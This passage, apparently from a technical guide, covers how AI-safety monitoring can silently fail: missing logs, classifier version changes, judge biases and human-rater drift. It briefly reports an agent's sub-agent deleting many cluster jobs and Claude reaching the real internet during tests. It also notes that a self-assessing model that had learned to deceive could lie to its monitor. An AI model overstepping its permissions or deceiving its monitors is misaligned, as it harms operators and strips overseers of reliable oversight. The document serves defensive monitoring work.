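Anyone who had estimated how many flags to expect could have noticed that flags were missing. Red-teamers were trying to get harmful answers on these platforms, so a working classifier should have flagged some of their conversations. The original classifier might have flagged more or fewer than the 378 that Sonnet 5 found, but if it was working, it would have been unlikely to flag none in eleven months.

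Anthropic wrote that the gap made "other, similar issues unknown to us" seem more likely, and the same report supports that view. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had stopped working for several model generations without anyone noticing. Staff discovered this while investigating odd behaviour in a recent model.

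In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log started an agent on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists. The biological-weapons gap could be repaired only because the raw transcripts had survived. If transcripts had been kept for only 30 days, about ten of the eleven months would have been lost.

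### Counts, schema tests and alerts on silence

The simplest check is to compare the number of conversations that enter the pipeline with the number that reach the log. The first count has to come from a system that does not depend on the log, such as the servers that answer users or the billing records. In the opening example, the servers would have handled 1,000,000 conversations, but the log would contain 900,000. Breaking the counts down by length would show that all the short conversations arrived and none of the long ones did. Operators should also break the counts down by product, region and software version, because the complete loss of a small group can be hard to see in a total. To catch truncation, they can compare the number of tokens billed with the number stored.

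Monitoring teams can detect a gap like Anthropic's by comparing the number of exchanges at the model servers with the number of classifier verdicts, including verdicts of "harmless". On the feedback platforms, this comparison would have shown roughly 400,000 exchanges a day with no verdict on record. Every exchange passes through the model servers, whichever platform it comes from, so the check works even if nobody has listed the platform in an inventory. A chart that shows only flags looks the same whether the classifier found nothing harmful or never ran.

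An independent blog post on the same disclosures, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), recommends that a switch that controls blocking should not also control logging. It also suggests that a separate service write an unalterable receipt, with a task number and the configuration version, before it lets a request through. A program can later match the receipts against the log. The advice comes from engineering experience, without measurements of how many failures it catches, and the post acknowledges that such checks add complexity.

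Investigations after an incident need the same comparison. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet, and reported three incidents. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while collecting files for METR, an independent evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic had dated the first incident to April 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The missing transcripts moved that date back to January.

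Schema tests confirm that each required field in a record exists, is filled in, and holds a value of the right type within a plausible range. Operators should run them before every software release and on live records, since some servers may upgrade without notice. In the OpenTelemetry example, a test that requires message text would fail on the first record from an upgraded server. A range test would catch a switch from seconds to milliseconds that changes a typical conversation length from 240 to 240,000.

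An alert on silence fires when expected flags do not arrive. How long it should wait before firing depends on how many flags are expected. At 289 flags a week, spread evenly, the classifier produces about 1.7 an hour. By chance, 18% of one-hour periods would have no flags, but only about 0.1% of four-hour periods would. If traffic falls at night, the alert needs a longer wait.

When flags are rare, a period without any is weak evidence about whether the logs are complete. If a classifier for biological weapons is expected to flag one conversation a month on average, three months in a row without a flag would still occur by chance about 5% of the time, even with complete logs. The operator then has to submit harmful test items and check that the resulting flags are logged.

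### Seeded events

A seeded event is a known test item that the operator sends through the live chain to check that the chain records and flags it. Suppose the operator sends 300 seeded events and finds all 300 in the log. If the logging software loses each event independently with probability q, the chance that all 300 reach the log is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. For q = 1% that chance is about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the loss rate is about 1%. When no events are lost, the bound is roughly three divided by the number sent. If one of the 300 had been lost, the bound would be about 1.6%.

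The bound applies only to conversations like the seeds. In the opening example, a test with 300 short seeds would recover every seed even though every long conversation was missing from the logs. If the mix of seeds matched the traffic, only 30 would be long, and recovering all 30 would still allow a loss of up to 9.5% among long conversations. An operator who knows that most harm occurs in long conversations should send 300 long seeds. The operator should also spread the seeds across the whole week, because a batch sent on Monday morning cannot reveal a server that drops records every night.

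Finding a complete failure takes far fewer seeds. One blatant request for help with a biological weapon, sent from a contractor's account in May 2025, would have revealed the failure by going through without being blocked or flagged. But somebody would first have had to think of testing the feedback platforms.

Seeds must also follow the same path as real traffic. Engineers tend to label test items as internal, which can break this rule. At Anthropic, a setting for internal use turned the monitoring off. Keeping the list of seeds outside the pipeline and subtracting them afterwards is safer. With one-in-100 sampling, only about three of 300 seeds would reach the classifier, so the operator has to bypass the sampling rule for seeds to test the later steps. If nobody then removed the seeds from the results, the weekly flag rate in the earlier example would rise from 1.445% to about 2.75%. Some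 seeds will go unflagged because the classifier's sensitivity is only 0.90. To test the connection alone, the operator can use items that the classifier has always flagged when tested directly.

Anthropic's training-data filters show how a seed can be too easy to catch. The company relied partly on canary strings, unique pieces of text that mark a page for exclusion. A seeded page with such a string would have exposed the misconfigured filter. But the transcripts also leaked because people had copied them before anyone added the strings, and only a seed without a string would have tested for that.

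Planted items can also be used to check what an outside company does with data. In November 2026, security researchers published tests of companies that host AI models, using canary tokens, which are planted data that alerts its owner when somebody uses it. Some hosts had suffered data compromises or appeared to be breaking their own data policies. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes users' requests to many hosts, responded by dropping three providers and removing 125 endpoints from its list of those that retain no data, some of them only as a precaution (*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026).

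Known incidents can serve as seeds for a retrospective search, though there are usually too few to put a tight limit on the miss rate. After the missed transcripts were discovered, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it selected. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. By the same arithmetic as for the 300 seeds, recovering four out of four only rules out a miss rate above about 53%. Even that limit may be too low, because incidents already found are probably easier to find than the rest.

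## Checking classifiers and AI judges when their version changes

Even when the log contains every conversation, an automated scorer (a classifier or an AI judge) still has to evaluate each one. Maintainers keep revising these scorers, and a revised scorer can give the same conversation a different verdict.

### What can change inside a scorer

Retraining a classifier can change the scale of its scores, so a cutoff of 0.80 may be stricter after the update than before. If the new classifier ranks all conversations in the same order as the old one but scores each of them 0.05 lower, it is just as good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, but it flags fewer of both at the old cutoff. It is safer to pick a new cutoff that gives the old specificity on a fixed set of labelled items than one that flags the usual 1.445% of this week's traffic. Matching the usual flag rate would also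 hide any real change in the AI system's behaviour that happened in the same week.

An AI judge also depends on its written instructions, which anyone with access can quickly edit. Some safety models, such as Llama Guard, take their policy from a prompt. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that people track the versions of such prompts no more carefully than they tracked model versions. They also point out that OpenAI offers its moderation model as "omni-moderation-latest", a name not tied to a version.

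Context length is the amount of text a scorer can read at once. A version with a longer context length will find harmful passages near the end of long conversations, past the point where the previous version stopped reading. Vendors do not always publish the limit. Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity, read only the first 501 characters of each text. Hartmann and colleagues note that its documentation did not mention this limit.

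Sampling settings control how random a language model's output is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, the least random setting, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. When problems are rare, random errors raise the flag rate because they add more flags than they remove. If a new setting flipped 1% of all verdicts in the weekly sample of 20,000, about three of the 289 flags would disappear and 197 new ones would appear, raising the flag rate from 1.445% to about 2.42%.

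Blank lines and other formatting can affect an AI judge's verdict. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges altered copies of answers whose correct verdicts were already known. On two of the three benchmarks where they tested formatting changes, the judges did worst, on average, when only the spacing, blank lines or indentation had changed. Each test had only ten items, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, a logging update that stores line breaks differently is a good reason to rerun the anchor set.

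### Why a better classifier breaks the comparison

Suppose the operator replaces the example classifier (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.99) with a better one (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.995). The true problem rate stays at 0.5%, but the flag rate falls by about a third, from 1.445% to 0.97%, because the new classifier raises half as many false flags.

The upgrade also makes the alarm less sensitive until somebody recomputes the alarm line. With the old classifier, the flag rate would cross the 1.70% line once the true rate reached about 0.79%, but with the new one the true rate has to reach 1.27%.

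Two judges with the same accuracy can flag very different shares of traffic, so comparing accuracy does little to predict such shifts. In another test, Dev and colleagues edited transcripts of AI agents so that 16 broke a rule and 16 complied. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the violations and passed 15 of the compliant transcripts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 and passed 12. Each was right 26 times out of 32. If those error rates held in live traffic and 0.5% of transcripts broke a rule, switching from Claude to Gemini would raise the flag rate from 6.6% to 25.3%. Sixteen transcripts of each kind are too few to estimate the error rates precisely.

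A new classifier can have the same overall sensitivity and specificity as the old one but miss more harm in one group of users. Suppose the weekly sample contains 90 harmful conversations in English and ten in Portuguese. The old classifier catches 81 of the English conversations and nine of the Portuguese ones, while the new one catches 85 and five. Both catch 90 in total, so if the number of false flags doesn't change, the flag rate is still 1.445%. But across the whole service, the number of harmful Portuguese conversations missed each week has risen from about 100 to 500.

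Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective API scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Operators therefore need error rates for each language, topic and type of harm, with enough anchor items in every group. With only ten harmful Portuguese items, for example, the new version might catch five where the old one caught nine. If only those four results changed, chance alone would move them all in the same direction about one time in eight.

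### The same text, scored twice by Perspective API

Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw repeatedly retrained the model behind it without giving users version numbers they could pin.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by re-scoring unchanged text. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them with something toxic. Its creators had scored the openings before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023, the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went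 the other way.

The size of the change depended on the type of harm. Perspective API also scores text for threats, profanity and other attributes, and the distribution of threat scores moved about twice as far as the distribution of main toxicity scores. Without human labels, nobody can tell from these data whether the newer version was more accurate.

Re-scoring also changed a public ranking. HELM, a benchmark that had been running for only about six months and covered 37 language models, had scored each model's output when the model joined. After Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored all the output, the measured share of toxic text changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd. Its text-davinci-002 fell three places although its score stayed at 0.101, because other models' scores had changed.

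Mixing classifier versions within one calculation causes a subtler error. Studies that use RealToxicityPrompts report results separately for toxic and non-toxic openings. If a researcher re-scores the continuations with a newer version but keeps the published scores for the openings, the toxic group still contains many openings that the newer version scores as mild. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the openings too, measured toxicity rose, especially in the toxic group, although the text was the same. An operator who charts flag rates for "high-risk" users has the same problem if a classifier assigns that label.

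Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to re-score a control set whenever they add a model, and to re-score every earlier model if the control set's scores have changed. This works only while the old text and the scorer are both available. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help migrating.

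Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that people can compare a successor's scores on the same texts. The release contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts, and some of the original posts may be gone. It also can't provide Perspective scores for texts outside the collection. An operator who uses a vendor's classifier could prepare for losing it by saving the anchor set and every version's scores on it.

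### Judges that are consistent and biased

Running a new AI judge twice on the same items is a quick way to check its consistency, but a consistent judge can still be biased. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, which mostly had to choose the better of two answers. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, had test–retest reliability above 0.95 but also a strong position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer came first or whichever came second. When every pair appears in both orders, a judge without this bias picks the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate differed from half by 12.5 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B's by 19.2.

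Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by only 0.2 points, so an operator who switched from it to the cheaper Flash model would introduce a bias. Switching to a newer model can also increase bias. On JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers, GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels better than GPT-4.1 did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 against 0.49 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But its position bias was 8.3 points, up from 5.3 for GPT-4.1.

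If an operator always shows the judge last month's answer first and this month's second, upgrading the judge can change the apparent win rate even when the answers are equally good. The change is about three points if the old and new judges favour the same position, and nearly 14 if they favour opposite positions. Presenting every pair in both orders cancels most of this change but doubles the number of judge calls.

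Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons with human verdicts, raw agreement exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Chance agreement probably explains only part of that gap. With two equally common verdicts, a judge with 85% raw agreement would have a kappa of 0.70, but the judges near 85% had about 0.5. The raw figure excludes ties, which may explain much of the remaining gap.

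### When the monitored model assesses itself

In the examples so far, the scorer was separate from the AI system, so an operator could keep one fixed while the other changed. Anthropic now also runs a scorer for which this is impossible, because Claude judges its own conversations (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each response, software appends a short instruction, and Claude replies with a brief assessment that covers whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, the priority for human review and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation.

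The method needs little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase at under 2%, whereas some separate safety models use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates are measured against another AI scorer, so a violation that both overlook doesn't count as a miss. Claude also learned the task from a stronger model's assessments, and 凤凰网 notes that it will share that model's blind spots.

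Zhang and colleagues see it as an advantage that the assessments improve as the models do, but this also means that every model release changes the scorer behind any chart of the results. Across four models of different sizes, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% to 96% at the same false-positive rate. At a true violation rate of 0.5%, the smallest model would flag 1.08% of a sample and the largest 1.48%. In a sample of 20,000, the number of real violations flagged would rise from 16 to 96, so a team that counted confirmed violations would see a sixfold increase with no change in how people use the system.

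Successive releases probably differ much less than that, but a small difference is harder to interpret. Suppose confirmed violations rise from 78 to 94 after a release. The new model may catch 94% of violations where the old one caught 78%. Or it may be no better at catching them, and violations may have become about 20% more common because a more capable model attracts more misuse.

The errors of the system and the scorer can also be correlated. A user who has persuaded Claude that a harmful request is harmless may have persuaded the scorer too, since the same model reads the same text. As 凤凰网 points out, a model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also lie in its assessments. The scorer would then detect the smallest share of bad behavior when the system was behaving worst.

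Anthropic has good reasons to keep the method anyway. According to 凤凰网, the method detected more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and it still caught most fraud after Anthropic removed all fraud examples from its training data. An operator could keep a usable time series by having a separate, frozen classifier score a sample of the same conversations through each release. The retired model could also assess a sample of its successor's conversations, as one part of testing both old and new models with both old and new monitors.

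A single release can change both the system and its scorer, even when the two are separate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the new model came with safeguards that produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Fable 5.1 also allows all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. If the share of blocked conversations fell after that release, the cause could be the model, the classifiers, the looser rule on vulnerability searches, or the users.

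The same risk applies to research that uses Claude to read conversations. In the tool Anthropic Insights, Claude answers fixed questions about a sample of conversations, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user, and software tallies some of the answers. A new version of Claude could change the tally even if the questions and conversations stay the same.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

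If the operator knows the new scorer's error rates, it seems possible to calculate the true problem rate and chart that instead. The second form of the observation equation has p in only one place. Subtracting 1 − specificity from both sides and dividing by (sensitivity + specificity − 1) leaves p alone:

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction removes the false alarm described at the start. With a flag rate of 2.44%, sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.98, the corrected rate is 0.0044 ÷ 0.88, or 0.50%.

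With a specificity of 0.981, however, the estimated problem rate rises from 0.50% to 0.61%. On an anchor set with 1,000 harmless items, this specificity means 19 false flags instead of 20, so a single item raises the estimate by more than a fifth. With 25 false flags, the estimate would be −0.07%, which is impossible. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the estimate only from 0.50% to 0.56%.

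The specificity matters so much because the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Harmless conversations account for 1.99 points of the 2.44% flag rate, so a small relative error in that share causes a large relative error in the remainder. The operator needs to know the specificity to within roughly f × p × Youden's J (the denominator of the formula) to estimate p to within a fraction f of its value.

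Estimating a true rate of 0.5% to within 20% requires knowing the specificity to within 0.09 percentage points. With 95% confidence, that would take about 97,000 correctly labelled harmless items. If the true rate were 0.05%, the same relative precision would take about 9.7 million. A more specific classifier would need far fewer items, about 4,700 at a specificity of 0.999 and a true rate of 0.5%.

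With only 1,000 harmless items, the corrected estimate of 0.50% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the true rate could be from zero to about 1.5%. Even if both versions score the same items, the estimated change between versions has a standard error of about 0.36 points, so the true problem rate could double from 0.5% to 1% in the week of the upgrade without showing clearly in the corrected series.

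The formula also requires error rates that apply to the system under test. Fiedler simulated a comparison in which a judge's J was 0.3 for one AI system and 0.6 for the other. Correcting both with the same error rates made the comparison more biased than leaving them uncorrected. On real exam questions, the shared correction once gave high confidence that the better system was worse. A stronger judge did not solve the problem. Gemma 4 31B had a higher J than Mistral Large for both systems' biology answers, but its J still differed widely between the two systems, at 0.53 and 0.18.

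Alternatively, people can label a random sample of the system's own conversations. With 1,000 labels and a true rate of 0.5%, the standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, less than half the correction's. PPI++ combines such labels with the scorer's verdicts on the full sample, and Fiedler found it steadier than the Rogan–Gladen formula when judges were poor. For problems this rare, though, adding the verdicts would reduce the standard error by only about 8%.

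Reading the flags is more efficient. If experts review all 488 flags in the false alarm and confirm 90, then

p = confirmed flags ÷ (sensitivity × sample size) = 90 ÷ (0.90 × 20,000) = 0.50%

The standard error is about 0.05 points, and the formula no longer uses specificity. The method also works fairly well for the masked deterioration, where the true rate was 1%. Even with the outdated sensitivity of 0.90, the 160 confirmed flags would give an estimate of 0.89%, compared with 0.33% from the Rogan–Gladen formula with outdated error rates.

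A large undetected fall in sensitivity would still mislead the operator, because a classifier that caught half as many problems would halve the estimate. The method also relies on people judging the flags correctly. If they wrongly confirmed one in 20 of the 398 false flags, the estimate would rise from 0.50% to 0.61%, an error as large as the one caused by a single misread item in the anchor set.

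## Keeping human ratings comparable when raters or instructions change

Counting confirmed flags works only if the people who confirm them keep to the same standard. The same is true in research on online communities. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used classifiers tuned to miss very little, which produced many false positives. 31 annotators then checked 4,850 comments, with three people reading each one. If the annotators had started judging comments more strictly halfway through, the estimated prevalence would have risen.

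Ordinary management decisions can move human ratings. The table lists plausible mechanisms, whose size an operator would have to measure.

| Change | How it can move the flag rate |
|---|---|
| Staff turnover | Newcomers are stricter or more lenient than the people they replace |
| New vendor or country | The whole pool changes at once, along with its training, dialect and sense of what is offensive |
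| Revised guidelines | The same raters apply a different rule |
| New interface | A slider or a shorter excerpt draws a different answer to the same text |
| Fatigue | Raters skim long conversations and miss harm near the end |
| Pay or quotas | Raters paid per item choose the quickest answer, often "harmless" |
| Raters' own AI tools | Several raters copy one chatbot's verdicts and make the same mistakes |

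*Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) tracked the rules of Reddit communities for seven and a half months and found that moderators edited just under 1% of them per week. At that rate, an operator's guidelines with 20 rules would change about every five weeks. One forum replaced a rule against politicians and CEOs with one against politicians, employers, landlords and police. An edit like that changes what the labels measure, so the operator should have the same conversations labelled under both versions, as described earlier.

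### When the mix of raters changes

Suppose software assigns conversations to raters at random, and strict raters flag 8% of those they read while lenient raters flag 4%. If each group supplies half the ratings, the overall flag rate is 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 4% = 6%. If several strict raters leave and the remaining ones supply only 20% of the ratings, the rate falls by a fifth, to 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 4% = 4.8%, even though the content is identical. A supervisor who checked each rater's record would find nothing wrong, because no rater's standard has changed.

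The same staffing change can hide a rise in problems. If problems became a quarter more common, strict raters would flag 10% and lenient raters 5%, but with the 20:80 mix the overall flag rate would still be 6%.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes a firm whose AI agent interviews job applicants by video. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings against a nine-part rubric. Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took about half. B scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than A. Between early May and 10 August, the agent improved by 0.48 standard deviations, but B's arrival lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw scores rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the raw scores rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after adjusting for reviewers.

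How much stricter B was than A depended on what they were rating. The gap was 1.40 standard deviations for delays in the agent's replies but only 0.13 for the structure of the conversation, and the two reviewers agreed on whether the video froze. B was more lenient on critical failures, flagging 2.2 percentage points fewer recordings than A within the same batches. A single strictness score per rater would therefore have adjusted the critical-failure rate in the wrong direction, so operators need a separate estimate of each rater's strictness for each type of harm.

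### When a rater's own standard changes

A rater's standard can also shift when the mix of items being rated changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students coloured dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, the blue share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% and stayed there from dot 351 to dot 1,000. By the end, students in the second group called dots blue that they would have rejected at the start, while the first group's answers hardly changed.

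Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change and varied the set-up in six more studies.

| Study | People analysed | Set-up | Result when prevalence changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots become rare | "Blue" widens |
| 2 | 39 | Students know that blue dots will become rarer | "Blue" widens |
| 3 | 91 | Some students get an instruction to stay consistent, and some of those can also earn a $10 bonus | "Blue" widens in all groups |
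| 4 | 37 | For some students, the blue share drops from 50% to 6% at once | "Blue" widens |
| 5 | 22 | Blue share rises from 6% to 50% | "Blue" narrows |
| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces become rare | "Threat" widens |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals fall from 33% to 4% | Students reject more ambiguous proposals |

The bonus in the third study helped a little. The estimated effect, a coefficient in a logistic model, was 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus, 22.0 with neither and 27.8 with the instruction alone. Telling raters to be consistent is therefore unlikely to be enough.

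The seventh study comes closest to policy rating, because students judged short proposals against a norm. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but present it as a remedy for itching. However, the students judged 240 proposals and were not professional raters with a written policy and months of practice.

Later experiments have reproduced the colour result, including two in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. It is less clear whether the effect is general. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites work in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the experimenter also widened the range of the rarer category, and studies in which it appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

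Feedback can reverse the effect. Levari and colleagues never told participants whether their answers were right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people do the dot task both with and without feedback after every answer, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. The 51 people they analysed called more of the dots blue without feedback, as before, but fewer with it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they answer "yes" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that their mistakes are mostly false alarms and become cautious. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had done the feedback version first did not widen the category afterwards. Raters who train with feedback might also stay cautious in their live work.

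Much more evidence shows that people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. When targets were rare, people were about 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report one, although their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. Feedback after every trial made them more reluctant still. The 1.8 average is probably somewhat too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The paper also describes newer tests with road hazards and cancerous blood cells, in which withholding feedback removed the reluctance but did not reliably widen what people counted as a target. The blood-cell experiments, reported in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, included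 experts as well as novices.

### What raters do as violations become rarer

These experiments imply that an improving AI system can change how raters judge it, though the direction of the change depends on how the raters work. Suppose raters read 1,000 conversations a week. One hundred clearly break the policy, and another 100 are borderline cases that the policy allows. The raters flag all the clear violations and 20 of the borderline cases, for a total of 120 conversations, or 12%. Then the system improves, and clear violations fall to 50.

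Raters without feedback might now flag 60 of the borderline cases, which would raise the flag rate to 11%, and the chart would show almost no improvement. Raters with constant feedback might become reluctant to flag, and mark only 30 clear cases and five borderline ones. The rate would then be 3.5%, and a real halving would look like a fall of more than two-thirds. The sizes of these shifts are invented, and only their directions come from the experiments.

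When raters read only flagged conversations, the share of violations they see depends on what the classifier flags. In the masked deterioration described at the start, real problems rose from 31% to 62% of all flags. If the raters got no feedback, they might narrow their idea of a violation, as participants did in Levari and colleagues' fifth study, and confirm fewer than 160 problems. That would weaken the evidence that problems had become more common.

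An operator also influences raters through gold items, which are test items with known answers that many labelling services mix into the work. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment in which 290 people used a medical labelling app to sort images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. A third of the images were gold items, which gave immediate feedback and counted towards prizes. The share of cancerous cells was either 20% or 50% among the gold items, and always 20% among the other images. When 20% of the gold items were cancerous, individual participants missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the normal ones. When 50% were cancerous, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms. A vendor that changes the balance of its gold items could therefore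 change the flag rate even if the live items stay the same.

The answer format also affected error rates. Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave a probability with a slider. When 20% of the gold items were cancerous, individuals missed cancerous cells about equally often with both formats. But when Epping and colleagues combined nine answers per image, the yes/no groups missed 28% of cancerous cells and the slider groups missed far fewer. Recalibrating the slider probabilities against the gold items, first for each person and then for the group, reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

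Adding more raters doesn't remove a bias they share. In earlier laboratory data where 10% of the cells were cancerous, Epping and colleagues found that individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells and that majority voting missed even more. If each rater independently misses 60% of violations, a majority vote of seven raters misses 71%.

### How much examiners drift

Examination boards check their markers with answers that experts have scored, and these checks give some idea of how far trained people drift in real work. *Changes in the severity of marking* analyses such checks from England's 2008 national English writing tests. On the shorter of two tasks, new markers began 0.9 of a mark too strict and had become half a mark more lenient by the fifth check. Experienced markers began 0.4 of a mark too strict and became a quarter of a mark more lenient. Both groups moved closer to the experts'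 marks, but they still marked early and late scripts to different standards. Most other changes were not statistically significant. The markers knew which scripts were checks and that they could lose their jobs over poor results, so they may have drifted differently in ordinary marking.

*Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) followed essay raters through five periods and found that they drifted towards the group's mean. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covered 2002 to 2014, found that individual raters' strictness and consistency were not stable. An operator therefore cannot safely measure a rater's strictness once and reuse the figure the following year.

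The effect on final results can still be small. Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company, examined three years of US school tests and estimated that drift had changed students' scores by less than one point, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points (*A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, 2019). This is less reassuring for AI monitoring, because a student's score combines many answers, which limits the effect of one rater's shift, whereas a flag rate for rare problems depends heavily on where raters set a single threshold. One extra false flag per 100 harmless conversations is enough to produce the false alarm described at the start.

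### Hidden repeats and shared items

Hidden repeat items show whether a rater's standard has moved. Experts label perhaps 200 conversations, most of them borderline because easy cases rarely reveal a shift. The operator removes dates and other clues, then mixes a few of these conversations into each rater's ordinary queue every day without giving feedback on them. Some months later, the operator sends the same set again. Suppose a rater changes 25 verdicts between the two rounds, 20 from "harmless" to "violation" and five the other way. Random wavering would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 250 times, so the rater has probably become stricter. A variance study would also estimate the size of this wavering.

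The method assumes that raters do not recognise or remember the items, and that the items still resemble live traffic. Repeats also change the mix of items raters see. If repeats make up a tenth of the queue and half of them are violations, the share of violations in the queue rises from 0.5% to about 5.5%. The operator should keep the number and mix of repeats constant, or the check may itself cause drift.

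Showing raters known violations as real ones become rarer might keep their standards steady. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which a short burst of common targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report rare ones afterwards. Those experiments used search tasks, so an operator should test the idea on policy ratings before relying on it.

When a new vendor or team takes over, both pools should rate some of the same conversations. Zhang and Esposito recommend sending part of every batch to two raters, keeping at least one rater the same across all batches, and estimating the differences between raters within batches before reporting any trend. If the old pool flags 60 of 1,000 shared conversations and the new pool flags 48, the gap can't come from the AI system. Using that gap to adjust the other ratings assumes that the shared conversations are typical and that the gap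 stays the same. If all raters become stricter together, the shared conversations won't reveal it, so the operator needs to mix in conversations with fixed reference labels, without telling raters which ones they are.

If the old raters have already left, the operator can draw a random sample of, say, 5,000 conversations they rated, hide their verdicts and mix the conversations into the new pool's work, under the same version of the guidelines. Suppose the old pool flagged 6% of these conversations, and the charted rate has since fallen to 4.8%. If the new pool flags about 4.8% of the old conversations, the change of raters explains the fall. If it flags about 6%, the fall probably reflects a real change in the system or its use. The new pool's rate would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

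Re-rating old conversations works only if the operator has kept the full text and raters judge it as they would have at the time. A joke about a politician may read differently after an assassination. The earlier raters' standards may also have drifted before they left, so it helps to sample conversations from several past months.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

If the operator knows which group produced each rating, the simplest fix is to calculate each group's rate separately and average the rates with constant weights. In the example with strict and lenient raters, each group gets a weight of one half, however many raters it has. The result is 6% both before and after some of the strict raters leave. With 2,000 ratings a week, the standard error rises from 0.53 to 0.72 percentage points, because half the weight now rests on fewer strict ratings.

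Reweighting assumes that both groups receive comparable conversations. If a manager sends the worst cases to the strict raters, part of their 8% comes from the cases rather than their strictness. Reweighting also assumes that each group's standard stays the same, and it fails once a group has no raters left. Equal weights keep the series consistent but don't establish that 6% is the true rate.

Rater-severity models estimate an adjustment for each reviewer instead of each group. Zhang and Esposito treat a score as the sum of the agent's state in that batch, the reviewer's strictness and random noise. Overlap between reviewers makes it possible to separate the agent's state from the reviewer's strictness. Educational testers have long used related models. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) presents one for answers that each have several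 ratings.

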